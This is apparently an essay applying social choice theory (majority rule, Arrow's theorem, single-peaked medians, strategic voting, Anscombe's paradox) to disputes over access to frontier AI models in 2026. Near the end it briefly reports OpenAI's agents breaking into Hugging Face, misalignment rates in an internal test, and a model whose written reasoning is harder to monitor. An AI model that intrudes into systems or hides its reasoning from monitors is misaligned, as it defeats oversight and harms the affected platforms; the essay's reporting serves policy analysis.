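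Under the all-affected principle, nationality is a poor guide to whose preferences should count. A foreign hospital lost a defensive tool, and foreigners also stood to suffer if attackers misused the models. The all-subjected principle gives a less certain result. The order bound Anthropic and threatened nobody who merely used Claude, so on a strict reading the company had a claim to be heard and its foreign customers did not. On a broader reading those customers had a claim too, because the United States also claims authority, through its export law, over foreigners who pass controlled technology on to others. Weighting by stakes would give the foreign engineer whose job depended on the models more say than an American who used them to plan a holiday. It could also give Americans more say overall if officials had good evidence that the likely targets of attacks were in the United States.

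Valentini offers another ground for complaint. As an Italian citizen living in Britain during the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, she felt more wronged by her exclusion from that vote than by having no vote for the US president, even though she thought the presidency affected her more. She had moved to Britain under one set of terms, and the British were changing them without her. Foreigners who had built their work on Anthropic's models could make a similar complaint. The counter-argument is that the terms always allowed for this, since the United States has had export controls for decades, just as every member state always had the right to leave the EU. This counter-argument would be more persuasive if the government had used the power in this way before, but Protect Democracy alleges that it never had.

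Valentini also holds that nobody can be obliged to hold a vote that is impossible to organise. A worldwide ballot on Mythos 5 was impossible, and officials may have to act before they consult anyone in an emergency. But that excuses only the first hours without consultation. The controls lasted eighteen days, long enough for officials to hear from Anthropic's foreign staff and customers, and from allied governments on behalf of everyone else.

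## Can conflicting rankings be combined into one access rule?

After deciding whose preferences count, someone still has to combine those preferences into one rule. This is fairly easy with two options, but with three, the method of counting can decide the result.

### Two options

Suppose the only choice is between general access (G) and vetted access (V). In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only aggregation rule that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists them as universal domain, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Universal domain means that the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes. Anonymity means that the result stays the same if two voters, such as a bank and a hospital, swap ballots. Neutrality means that the rule favors neither option, so if every voter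 switched sides, the result would switch too. Positive responsiveness means that a voter who moves from V to G never helps V, and turns a tie into a win for G.

The proof is short when the number of voters is even. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If G and V have equal numbers of votes and every voter switches sides, the count stays the same, but neutrality requires the result to reverse. The result must therefore be a tie, because only a tie stays the same when reversed. Positive responsiveness then means that whichever side gains a voter wins, and it still wins if it gains more. A similar argument covers odd numbers of voters.

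May's theorem also shows which conditions other rules violate. Weighting votes by stakes or letting a security agency decide violates anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for one option violates neutrality. Favoring one option can be justified, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. When one of the two options is to publish the weights (O), a similar presumption against publishing seems reasonable because nobody can undo it.

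### Nine stakeholders and four ways of counting

Now put all three options on the ballot and let nine stakeholders rank them.

| Stakeholders | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four start-ups | O | G | V |
| Three security agencies | V | G | O |
| Two hospitals | G | V | O |

Four common methods turn these rankings into three different winners.

| Method | How it works | Sums | Winner |
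|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places wins | O 4, V 3, G 2 | O |
| Run-off | The option with fewest first places drops out, and its voters move to their next choice | G drops out, then V 5, O 4 | V |
| Pairwise majority | The option that beats each of the others head to head wins | G beats O 5–4 and V 6–3 | G |
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second, none for a third | G 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, O 8, V 6 + 2 = 8 | G |

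Plurality picks an option that five of the nine rank last and that would lose to either rival in a head-to-head vote. The run-off does a little better, but it eliminates G for having few first places, although G would have beaten either finalist. Most people will probably prefer G, and a good argument for it is that a majority would prefer it to whatever else the group chose. But only two of the nine rank G first. It may be a poor compromise if the start-ups and the agencies both find it barely tolerable, and we can't tell from the rankings whether they do.

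The list of options can matter as much as the voting method. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins under plurality voting with 48%.

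The nine stakeholders face the same problem. If the ballot contains two versions of O and the four start-ups split evenly between them, V wins a plurality election with three votes. Under the Borda count, an extra version can instead help its supporters. Suppose somebody adds a version of O with a clumsier licence, and all nine rank it just below the original. With four options, the points run from three down to zero, and the totals are O 17, G 16, V 13 and the clumsier version 8. O now wins, although nobody has changed their ranking of the original three options. Near-duplicates are easy to produce because an access rule has several parts and a drafter can change any of them slightly.

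### Three blocs and a cycle

In the nine-stakeholder profile, at least one option beats both of the others. That isn't always so. Take three blocs of equal size.

Open-source maintainers rank O>V>G. They want the weights so that they can inspect and adapt the model. Their second choice is for trained defenders to get the full model. They rank a public service last because its safeguards would refuse their security work, while determined attackers would find ways around those safeguards.

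Security agencies rank V>G>O, in order of how much control each option leaves them.

Small organisations, such as community banks and rural clinics, rank G>O>V. They prefer G because a ready-made service suits them best. O comes second because a local supplier could run an open model for them. They rank V last because they expect to be left off the list.

The maintainers and the small organisations prefer O to V, so O beats V by two blocs to one. The maintainers and the agencies prefer V to G, so V beats G. The agencies and the small organisations prefer G to O, so G beats O. Each bloc's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

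If the group votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O against V | O | O against G | G |
| V against G | V | V against O | O |
| G against O | G | G against V | V |

The option left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who wants V schedules G against O first. An official can set the same agenda without a formal ballot by asking in March whether a model should be open or a general service, and in April whether vetting should replace the option chosen in March. The chair or official must know roughly what everybody wants, and the blocs might foresee the second vote and vote insincerely in the first.

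Switching to another voting method doesn't help here. Under plurality, each option gets one bloc's votes, and under the Borda count, each gets the same total. No rule that treats all blocs equally and all options equally can pick a single winner, because the options occupy symmetric positions in the rankings. The group needs a lottery, a default option or more information than the rankings contain.

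Cycles among blocs of different sizes are easier to resolve. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The ranked pairs method drops the narrowest victory, A over B, so B ranks first. But with the same rankings, C wins under the Borda count and A wins under a run-off, so the winner still depends on the method.

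How often cycles occur depends on how rankings are distributed among voters. When three voters rank three options without ties, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle. If every combination were equally likely, cycles would become more likely as voters and options were added. Real preferences aren't random, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work in which even small systematic departures from randomness make cycles much rarer.

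### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had found a fault in one method of combining rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could avoid such faults, and set out the conditions a good one should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives these conditions in their modern form.

| Condition | Requirement | In an access dispute |
|---|---|---|
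| Universal domain | The rule accepts every possible profile of complete, consistent rankings | Officials can't refuse to count a maintainer who ranks V above G because they find the ranking odd |
| Ordering | The result is itself a complete, consistent ranking, perhaps with ties | If the result puts O above V and V above G, it puts O above G |
| Weak Pareto | If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the result | If every stakeholder prefers V to withholding the model, the result puts V higher |
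| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two | The result for G against O stays the same if some people change their minds about V |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preference prevails on every pair in every profile | No agency or company always gets its way regardless of what the others want |

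Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite group of at least two people.

Each familiar rule violates at least one of these conditions. Pairwise majority violates ordering, as the example of the three blocs shows. Letting the agency decide violates non-dictatorship, and a fixed policy of V regardless of preferences violates weak Pareto. The Borda count violates independence. In the nine-stakeholder profile, it ranks G above O by 11 points to 8. If the four start-ups swap their second and third choices, so that they rank O>V>G, G falls to 7 points and O stays at 8. O now ranks above G, even though no stakeholder has changed their preference between the two.

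The proof shows that power must become concentrated in smaller and smaller groups. A group can force O over G if the result ranks O above G whenever every member does and everyone outside the group ranks G above O.

The first step shows that a group that can force one pair controls every pair. Suppose a group can force O over G. Let its members rank O>G>V, and let everybody else put G first and rank O and V in any order. The result puts O above G because the group can force it, and G above V because everybody agrees on that. By ordering, it must also put O above V. By independence, only how people rank O against V can affect that pair, and the outsiders were free to rank those two either way. So the group gets O above V whenever its members all want it. Repeating the argument with different letters covers the remaining pairs.

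By weak Pareto, everybody together controls every pair. The second step is to divide any controlling group with two or more members into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks O>V>G, the second part V>G>O, and anybody outside the group G>O>V, which are the rankings of the three blocs. Both parts prefer V to G, so the result puts V above G.

If the combined ranking puts O above G, the first part has forced this alone, since everyone else prefers G to O. If it doesn't, V must be above O because V is above G, and only the second part prefers V to O. By independence, whichever part got its way would do so again in every profile with the same split on that pair. That part can therefore force the ranking of one pair, and by the first step it controls every pair. The controlling group can be split again in the same way until it has one member, who is a dictator.

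### What follows from the theorem, and what doesn't

Arrow's theorem rules out a method that meets its conditions for every possible profile, but a group has to deal only with the profile it actually has. The political scientist William Riker therefore claimed too much when he took the theorem as proof that government by the will of the people is incoherent. For the nine stakeholders, pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking of G, then V, then O. If everybody ranked G first, all four methods in the table would pick it. In some families of profiles, majority preferences never form a cycle, including those where everybody judges the options along one common scale.

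Arrow described his conditions as value judgements, so a group may reject one, and independence is the usual candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds surprisingly little in the literature to justify it, and reports Gerry Mackie's objection based on the 2000 US presidential election. Under independence, the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush cannot depend on where voters placed Ralph Nader, although Nader was on the ballot and plainly relevant. Similarly, an official can learn something about how a stakeholder sees O and G from her view of V, and it's hard to see why the official should have to ignore that information.

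Arrow's requirement that collective preferences form an ordering can be relaxed so that only strict preferences have to be consistent, and ties need not be. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that even then, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives power to an oligarchy. Its members get their way when they agree, and any one of them can stop the group from strictly preferring an option she ranks lower.

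Weak Pareto is the hardest condition to give up, but unanimity sometimes means little. In the encyclopedia's example, two men both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Two rival banks might likewise both prefer V to G because each expects to take the only place on the list. Their agreement rests on beliefs that can't both be true, so it is a poor reason to choose V.

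The theorem doesn't make every collective choice arbitrary. A chair can exploit a cycle only if she chooses the order of the votes after learning what people want. If a group fixes its method, options and voting order beforehand, some results will still look odd, but they will be much harder to rig.

### Counting how much people care

Arrow's rules use only rankings and ignore how strongly people feel, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. In 1970 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen extended the framework to allow such information, and with enough of it Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds.

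Suppose the three blocs could score the options on one reliable scale of how well each bloc would fare.

| Bloc | O | V | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source maintainers | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Security agencies | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Small organisations | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 17 |
| Total if small organisations' points count double | 21 | 20 | 27 |

The rankings are the same as before, but V now wins. It has the highest total because the maintainers mind it so little.

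The last row shows that G wins if a clinic's point is worth two of an agency's. Each bloc's scores might accurately show how much more it likes one option than another, while nobody knows how a clinic's points compare with an agency's. Sen proved that the impossibility remains if strength of preference can be measured only within each person, so using scores to avoid it requires comparing those strengths across people.

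Adding up scores requires comparing one bloc's gains with another's losses. Choosing the option that is best for whichever bloc fares worst requires only comparing how well off the blocs are. With the original scores, at least one bloc scores 1 under O and under V, but none scores below 3 under G, so this second rule selects G, while the totals favor V. Better measurement wouldn't settle which of the two rules to use.

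The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up individual values. In 1955 he considered people who choose between uncertain prospects by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. If the collective ranking works the same way and respects every unanimous preference or indifference, it must rank options by a weighted sum of individual values. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so it leaves open how to compare values between people. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which is usually not the case in disputes about access.

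The difficulty with this escape is measurement. Asking people how satisfied they would be favors those who are hardest to satisfy: a bank that would be very dissatisfied without the newest model would count for more than a clinic that had learned to manage without it. Counting something observable, such as days of lost service at a hospital, makes comparison easier, but someone must first decide that lost days matter more than, for example, a researcher's freedom to study the model. As with votes weighted by stakes, a rough comparison is good enough only when the gap is large, and the gap between V and G in the table is just two points.

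Stakeholders could instead grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the group could rank the options by their middle grade. With an odd number of people, this method meets all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow came to favor the idea late in life, and in a 2012 interview he described it as a possibility that his theorem didn't include. The method works only if people mean the same thing by each grade. If one person uses "terrible" for a breached power grid and another uses it for an inconvenient form, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings do, and a similar impossibility result applies.

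### How AI researchers have used these results

Most of this work is about how a model should behave, and hardly any is about who may use one. The main subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers those people prefer. When they disagree, the training still combines their judgements, usually in a way nobody chose.

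Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose openly how to combine conflicting rankings. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers to the same prompt, an explicit rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains on the result. They conclude from the literature since Arrow that a method that uses only rankings and avoids dictators, oligarchs and vetoes has to relax independence of irrelevant alternatives. They also warn that some standard training methods implicitly use the Borda count, which handles near-duplicate answers badly.

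Some of the remedies Conitzer and colleagues propose suit behaviour better than access. A chatbot can respond to a controversial question with three typical answers, and groups that disagree can each have their own model. Developers can combine G and V in a similar way, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but they can't publish weights for one group only. Conitzer and colleagues mention access only briefly, near the end, where they remark that social choice could help determine which systems are built in the first place.

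Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, is more pessimistic about the same training method, arguing from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can be used to train a model while treating everyone who gives feedback equally. But the Borda count treats all voters equally and breaks independence instead, so equal treatment isn't the obstacle. There could also be a unique best rule even if no rule meets every condition, since people might have good reasons to give up one condition rather than another. Mishra concedes in a footnote that non-dictatorship is a weak requirement, because a rule that gave two people all the power would satisfy it.

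The paper's main example also contains a slip. Of those giving feedback, 30% rank three answers 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Mishra says plurality chooses answer 1 and majority rule chooses answer 2. But plurality chooses answer 2, with 45%, and answer 1 wins a run-off by 55 to 45 once answer 3 drops out. In pairwise votes the three answers form a cycle, so none beats both of the others.

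Mishra's practical advice, that developers should publish the voting rule they use, is better than the argument for it. Otherwise, two companies could train different models from the same feedback and no auditor could tell why. The advice applies at least as strongly to access. If the same nine rankings can produce O, V or G, an official who publishes the responses to a consultation but not the method of combining them omits what may have decided the outcome.

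A consultation on access would also have to rely on a sample of the people affected. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies decisions made from random samples of people and issues, with AI training as one application. When each issue has two possible outcomes, a majority vote in a large enough sample comes close to what would best satisfy the whole population. With three or more outcomes, a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, which Qiu traces to the possibility of cycles. A bigger survey would measure the preferences of the three blocs more accurately without removing the cycle among them.

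Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, come closest to addressing access. They identify points in the development of an AI system at which affected people could share in a decision. The earliest is authorisation, the decision about whether anybody should build and deploy a system for a given use at all. Another is deployment, when somebody has to judge whether the finished system meets the agreed requirements.

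For authorisation, Bachmann and colleagues suggest that stakeholders agree in advance on what to measure and what score the system must reach. A voting method that selects several winners could choose the measures, so that the list includes some of each affected group's concerns. The median of people's proposals could set each threshold. Suppose five stakeholders propose 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 20% as the largest share of dangerous requests that a model may answer and still go on general release. The median is 0.5%, while the average is 4.32%, almost entirely because one person proposed 20%. Bachmann and colleagues know of no established method for choosing measures and thresholds together.

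The proposal would require a separate authorisation for each use of a general-purpose system. This would be hard to apply to a model that millions of people use for purposes nobody listed beforehand, and nobody could enforce it once the weights are public. The framework also hasn't been tested with real stakeholders. It covers whether a system may be deployed for a given purpose and under what requirements, but not who may use it, so a vetted-access programme would still need a way to decide which hospitals and banks get in.

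## Does a single scale from closed to open remove the cycles and the incentive to misreport?

The three blocs ended up in a cycle because they didn't judge the options along a common line. One such line runs from vetted access (V) through general access (G) to publishing the weights (O). A stakeholder has single-peaked preferences on this line if, on either side of her favourite, she likes options less the further away they are. With three options, this only means she doesn't rank G last.

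### The median favourite wins

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences guarantee a pairwise majority winner when the number of voters is odd. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) describes this winner as the median of the voters' favourites. The nine stakeholders, whose rankings gave three different winners under four methods, all have single-peaked preferences. Their favourites, ordered from open to closed, are O, O, O, O, G, G, V, V, V, so the median is the fifth, G.

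The median option, G, beats each alternative by a majority. The six voters whose favourite is O or G all prefer G to V, because V lies beyond G on the line from their side. They are always a majority, because they include the median voter and everyone on her open side. By the same argument from the other end, the five voters whose favourite is G or V prefer G to O. This works for any number of options on the line. With an even number of voters there can be two middle favourites, and Black let one member of the group break the tie.

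The cycle depended on the open-source maintainers, who ranked O>V>G and so put both ends of the line above the middle. Reordering the options on the line wouldn't have helped, because each option was some bloc's last choice, and so some bloc would always have ranked the middle one last. A few voters like the maintainers need not create a cycle, though. If one of the four start-ups ranked O>V>G, G would still beat V by five votes to four.

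### A useful lie in the run-off

A pairwise winner is only as good as the rankings people report, and they may have reasons to lie. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that this problem is nearly universal, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently two years later. The theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, accepts every possible profile of rankings, and allows each of at least three options to win under some profile. Unless such a rule makes one voter a dictator, it is not strategy-proof, meaning that under some profile a voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

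With honest ballots, the run-off picked V, the start-ups' last choice. Suppose two of the four start-ups vote for G instead of O. The first count is now G 4, V 3, O 2, so O is eliminated. Its two votes go to G, which beats V by six to three. All four start-ups are better off than if all of them had voted honestly.

The theorem is about a single voter acting alone, but this example uses two. If only one start-up switched to G, the three options would tie with three votes each. If the tie-break then removed O or V, G would win the final, so that start-up would also have gained.

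The start-ups' misreporting is fairly easy to excuse, since G is arguably the best compromise anyway. But anyone who read the ballots afterwards would conclude that four of the nine wanted general access most, when only two did. Misreporting this way also requires a decent guess about how the others will vote, which large organisations with lobbyists can make more easily than a clinic can.

### Why the trick fails with a median

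Suppose each stakeholder reports only a favourite, and the median is chosen. The start-ups want a result closer to O, but they already vote for O. If two of them reported G instead, the median would stay at G, and if two reported V, it would move to V, which is worse for them. A voter can move the median only by reporting a position on the opposite side of it from her favourite, and that moves the result away from what she wants.

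Suppose five stakeholders want vetted access to last 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 days before a model opens to the public. Setting the period at the average gives 42 days, but the person who wants 60 can raise it to exactly 60 by reporting 150. If the median is used instead, the period is 30 days whether she reports 60 or 150, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules have this property. He considered rules that ask only for favourites, treat all voters alike and never choose an option when everybody prefers another. On a single line, the strategy-proof ones all take the median of the voters' favourites and some fixed ballots. Somebody writes these ballots into the rule beforehand, and there are fewer of them than voters.

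Fixed ballots can build in caution about a choice that nobody can reverse. If nine stakeholders vote and the rule adds two fixed ballots for O, two for G and four for V, the median is the ninth of seventeen ballots. V then wins if five stakeholders want it, but O needs seven. With the favourites above, the totals are O 6, G 4 and V 7, and G still wins. Nobody gains by lying under this rule either.

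Weymark also describes Moulin's wider family of rules, which can give some voters more power than others. This family includes votes weighted by stakes, as long as the weights are fixed before anyone votes. A hospital would then gain nothing by lying about its favourite point on the scale, but it would still have good reason to exaggerate its stake.

All this depends on people's real preferences being single-peaked. If each of the three blocs has one vote, the median of their first choices, O, G and V, is G, which the maintainers rank last. If the maintainers report V instead of O, the median becomes V, which they prefer to G. So under a median rule, a bloc that prefers both ends to the middle can gain by misreporting.

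### Is access really one line?

In 2023, Irene Solaiman proposed a gradient of release from closed to open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises it as running from a fully closed model through staged release, hosted access and access through a programming interface to downloadable weights and full openness. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) uses a similar spectrum and marks a break where the weights become public. The break doesn't affect Black's theorem, which uses only the order of the options, not the distances between them.

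But Zhang concedes in a footnote that licences, documentation and safeguards complicate the split between open and closed. A bigger complication is that these gradients mainly describe what the developer hands over, not who receives it. Suppose a developer lets 200 approved hospitals and security firms download the weights. Each of them can do more with the model than any subscriber can under G, but far fewer people can use it. A security firm that expects approval will call this more open than G, and a student will call it less open. If they can't agree on where an option sits, they have no common line on which to order the options.

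Toh and Jain also think that models should be sorted by purpose rather than by how developers release them, and they propose three tiers. "AI for Learning" covers deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously, with open weights where appropriate. "AI for Exploration" is for research and development, and its users face registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is available only to vetted organisations, whose access is recorded and can be revoked, and its weights are not public.

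A system gets a provisional tier on each of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, and its declared use together with its safety record. Its final tier is the highest of the four:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>domain</sub>, *T*<sub>use and safety</sub>)

A system that rates 3 for autonomy and 1 on everything else is therefore in the same tier as one that rates 3 throughout. Toh and Jain also express the breadth of access as a single number from 0 (no access) to 1 (anybody can download the model anonymously). The permitted breadth decreases as capability, autonomy and the possible consequences rise, and increases with demonstrated safety.

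Tiers do give a group a single scale to vote on, and taking the median vote would work well if people disagreed only about how strict to be. But several of the US disputes of 2026 would fall inside the top tier. The White House and Anthropic disagreed about whether to give 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, and the June directive sorted users by nationality. Putting a model in tier 3 doesn't settle which organisations should get access or whether nationality should matter. Nor does setting its breadth at 0.3, which could mean many American banks or a few hospitals in each of forty countries.

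Two people who agree on who should get access can also disagree about which capabilities to release, in which countries, or when. One rule might give American organisations the full model, while another gives vetted organisations everywhere a version without its attack skills. An American bank will probably find the first more open, and a French clinic the second. The line from O to V works only if the group has already agreed on what each of the three options includes.

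### Steering the result through several dimensions

Once an access rule has two or more adjustable parts, majority voting loses most of the stability it had on a single scale. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that majority cycles can then generally be expected to include almost all the options. Someone who controls the agenda can move from almost any proposal to almost any other through a series of majority votes. The assumptions are weak: a continuous function must be able to represent each voter's preferences, and no two voters' preferences may coincide even over a small region.

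In an invented example of how bad this can get, three parties must decide how many allied countries to admit to a model and how many weeks of vetted access should come before general release. A domestic industry group wants 0 countries and 12 weeks, the developer wants 12 countries and 12 weeks, and a security agency wants 6 countries and 24 weeks. Of any two proposals, each party prefers the one closer to its ideal, measured in a straight line with one country counted the same as one week. The last three columns give these distances, so smaller is better.

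| Proposal | Countries, weeks | Industry group | Developer | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6, 16 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| First amendment | 0, 19 | 7.0 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| Second amendment | 12, 25 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
| Third amendment | 6, 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 23.0 |

The industry group and the agency vote for the first amendment, the developer and the agency for the second, and the industry group and the developer for the third. Each amendment passes by two votes to one, but all three parties end up further from what they want than they were at the start. McKelvey's theorem also implies that such a chain can lead to proposals that everybody likes less than some alternative.

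Real votes need not wander at random, though. As with the three blocs, the parties may foresee the later votes and spoil the chair's plan. Steering a vote towards the centre of people's positions is also much easier than steering it away. One safeguard that is easy to add is a final vote between the last proposal and the original, which here would have restored the original unanimously.

Another remedy is to require a larger majority for each change. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no proposal can get 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite. This result would be better suited to a large public whose views are spread fairly smoothly than to a few organised blocs. In the example, two of the three parties make up 67% of the vote, so all three amendments would still pass.

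The group can instead vote on one question at a time, as Shepsle (1979) considered in response to this instability in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. The medians are 6 countries and 12 weeks. The parties have single-peaked preferences on each question, so Black's theorem applies and nobody gains by lying about either number. But the result of 6 countries and 12 weeks holds only while the rules forbid amendments that change both numbers at once. Otherwise, a proposal of 4 countries and 15 weeks would beat it, because the industry group and the agency both prefer that proposal.

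Separate votes also assume that a party's answer to one question doesn't depend on how the others are answered, but often it will. An agency might accept access for twenty countries if the model refused to write attack code, and for none if it didn't.

### Winning every vote and losing overall

Even when the questions are independent, voting on them separately can leave most people unhappy. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, who discussed it in her 1976 article *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will*. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five voters and three yes-no issues, which could easily be questions about an access rule.

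| Voter | Admit foreign hospitals | Let approved testers request attack code | Open to the public after 30 days | Issues lost if all three pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Result | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | |

Every measure passes, yet voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three issues. If the group voted on the whole package against its opposite, and each voter backed whichever matched more of her answers, the opposite would win by three to two. An official could truthfully announce that a majority supports each part of the new access rule even though a majority would prefer to reject all of it.

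Dropping the third measure helps, because voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 then each get their way on two of the three issues, and only voter 3 loses on all of them. But a majority prefers the full package to this shorter one, because three of the five voters want the third measure. A majority also prefers rejecting everything to the full package, and the shorter package beats rejecting everything by two votes to one, with two voters indifferent. The cycle therefore returns, even though each of the three questions could be settled by a show of hands.

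The paradox can't happen if the majorities average at least three-quarters across the issues, a rule due to Carl Wagner that Baharav and colleagues extend. If more than half the voters each lose on more than half the issues, then more than a quarter of all the answers are on losing sides, so the majorities average less than three-quarters. In the table they average only 60%.

The paradox also can't happen if the voters are similar enough. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result by Laffond and Lainé that rules it out when every two voters differ on less than about 41% of the issues. Start-ups and security agencies probably differ on more than that. A body that votes on access rules one issue at a time should therefore check the average majority, and put the finished package to a vote if that average falls short.

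A tier system can have a similar problem. Suppose three assessors rate a model on Toh and Jain's four measures. The first gives it a 3 for capability, the second a 3 for autonomy, and the third a 3 for consequences, and each gives it a 1 on the other measures. If the highest rating sets the tier, each assessor would put the model in tier 3. But if the group first takes the median on each measure, every median is 1, and the model ends up in the tier for open systems even though all three assessors wanted to restrict it. Toh and Jain don't specify how to combine several assessors' ratings, so a body that adopted their scheme would need to settle this first.

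### Exaggeration outside the ballot

Most parties to an access decision never vote. They make claims about risks and benefits, and even a strategy-proof rule such as the median leaves them with a strong incentive to exaggerate those claims. In the nine-stakeholder example, the security agencies can't shift the median from G to V by misreporting their own favourite, but if they persuade the two hospitals that G is dangerous, five of the nine will favour V and the median will move there. The start-ups can move the median to O by persuading just one hospital that open weights would protect it.

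Many people accused AI companies of doing this in 2026. In the Hindustan Times article *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, John Thickstun of Cornell University called OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face primarily a public-relations story. He thinks that by calling its technology dangerous, OpenAI implies that the technology is powerful and that the company deserves investment and a privileged regulatory position. His complaint is about how OpenAI framed the break-in, which did happen.

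Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a competition-policy group, made a milder case in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He believes many of the companies' worries are genuine, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals, including open-weight models, just as they seek money from investors. Rules against O would help protect them from that competition. But OpenAI signed the Open Weights letter in July, which would be surprising if it wanted to regulate open models out of existence.

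Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the concern, but we can infer little from it about whether a company has overstated the danger of a particular model, which is what matters for an access rule. In the other direction, Johnston (2026) alleges in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying attacks on people who warn about AI.

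These arguments identify motives to exaggerate, but they don't prove that anybody did. It is better documented that interested parties make claims outsiders can't check, as in the dispute between the White House and Anthropic over the company's computing capacity. Claims about benefits are hard to check for the same reason. According to Tom's Hardware, 3.4% of GPT-6 Astra's outcomes in one of OpenAI's internal tests were misaligned, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures may well be right, but OpenAI both ran the test and sells the model. Its admission that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor deserves more trust, because it makes the model harder to sell.

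A procedure can make some lies less useful. Under Toh and Jain's rule, a developer can't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by declaring that it is for education, because a model's purpose cannot lower the tier set by its capability. But the rule doesn't prevent exaggeration that raises the tier, since one inflated rating is enough to push a system into tier 3. A competitor could exploit this, and so could a developer that wanted an excuse to serve only large customers. Taking the median of several independent ratings on the same measure would protect against a single inflated or deflated rating.

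Zhang's proposal would make claims about misuse easier to test. Evaluators would describe the attacker they have in mind before testing a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. The description would cover six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without it, an agency and a developer can give different but truthful reports on the same model, because the agency is describing what a well-funded state could do with it and the developer is describing what a teenager could do.

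Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Officials can therefore ask anyone who claims that a model is dangerous to demonstrate it, in private if the demonstration would help attackers. They can't ask a developer to prove that its model is safe, but they can require it to disclose which attacks it tried and how many failed, and to let someone with no stake in the result choose some of the attacks.

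## Should experts' judgements of risk be combined instead of preferences?

A panel of experts might settle an access dispute better than a vote among stakeholders if the parties disagree mainly about facts. The factual questions are what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and who would gain most from using it. How much risk to accept for those gains is a question of values.

### From estimates to an access rule

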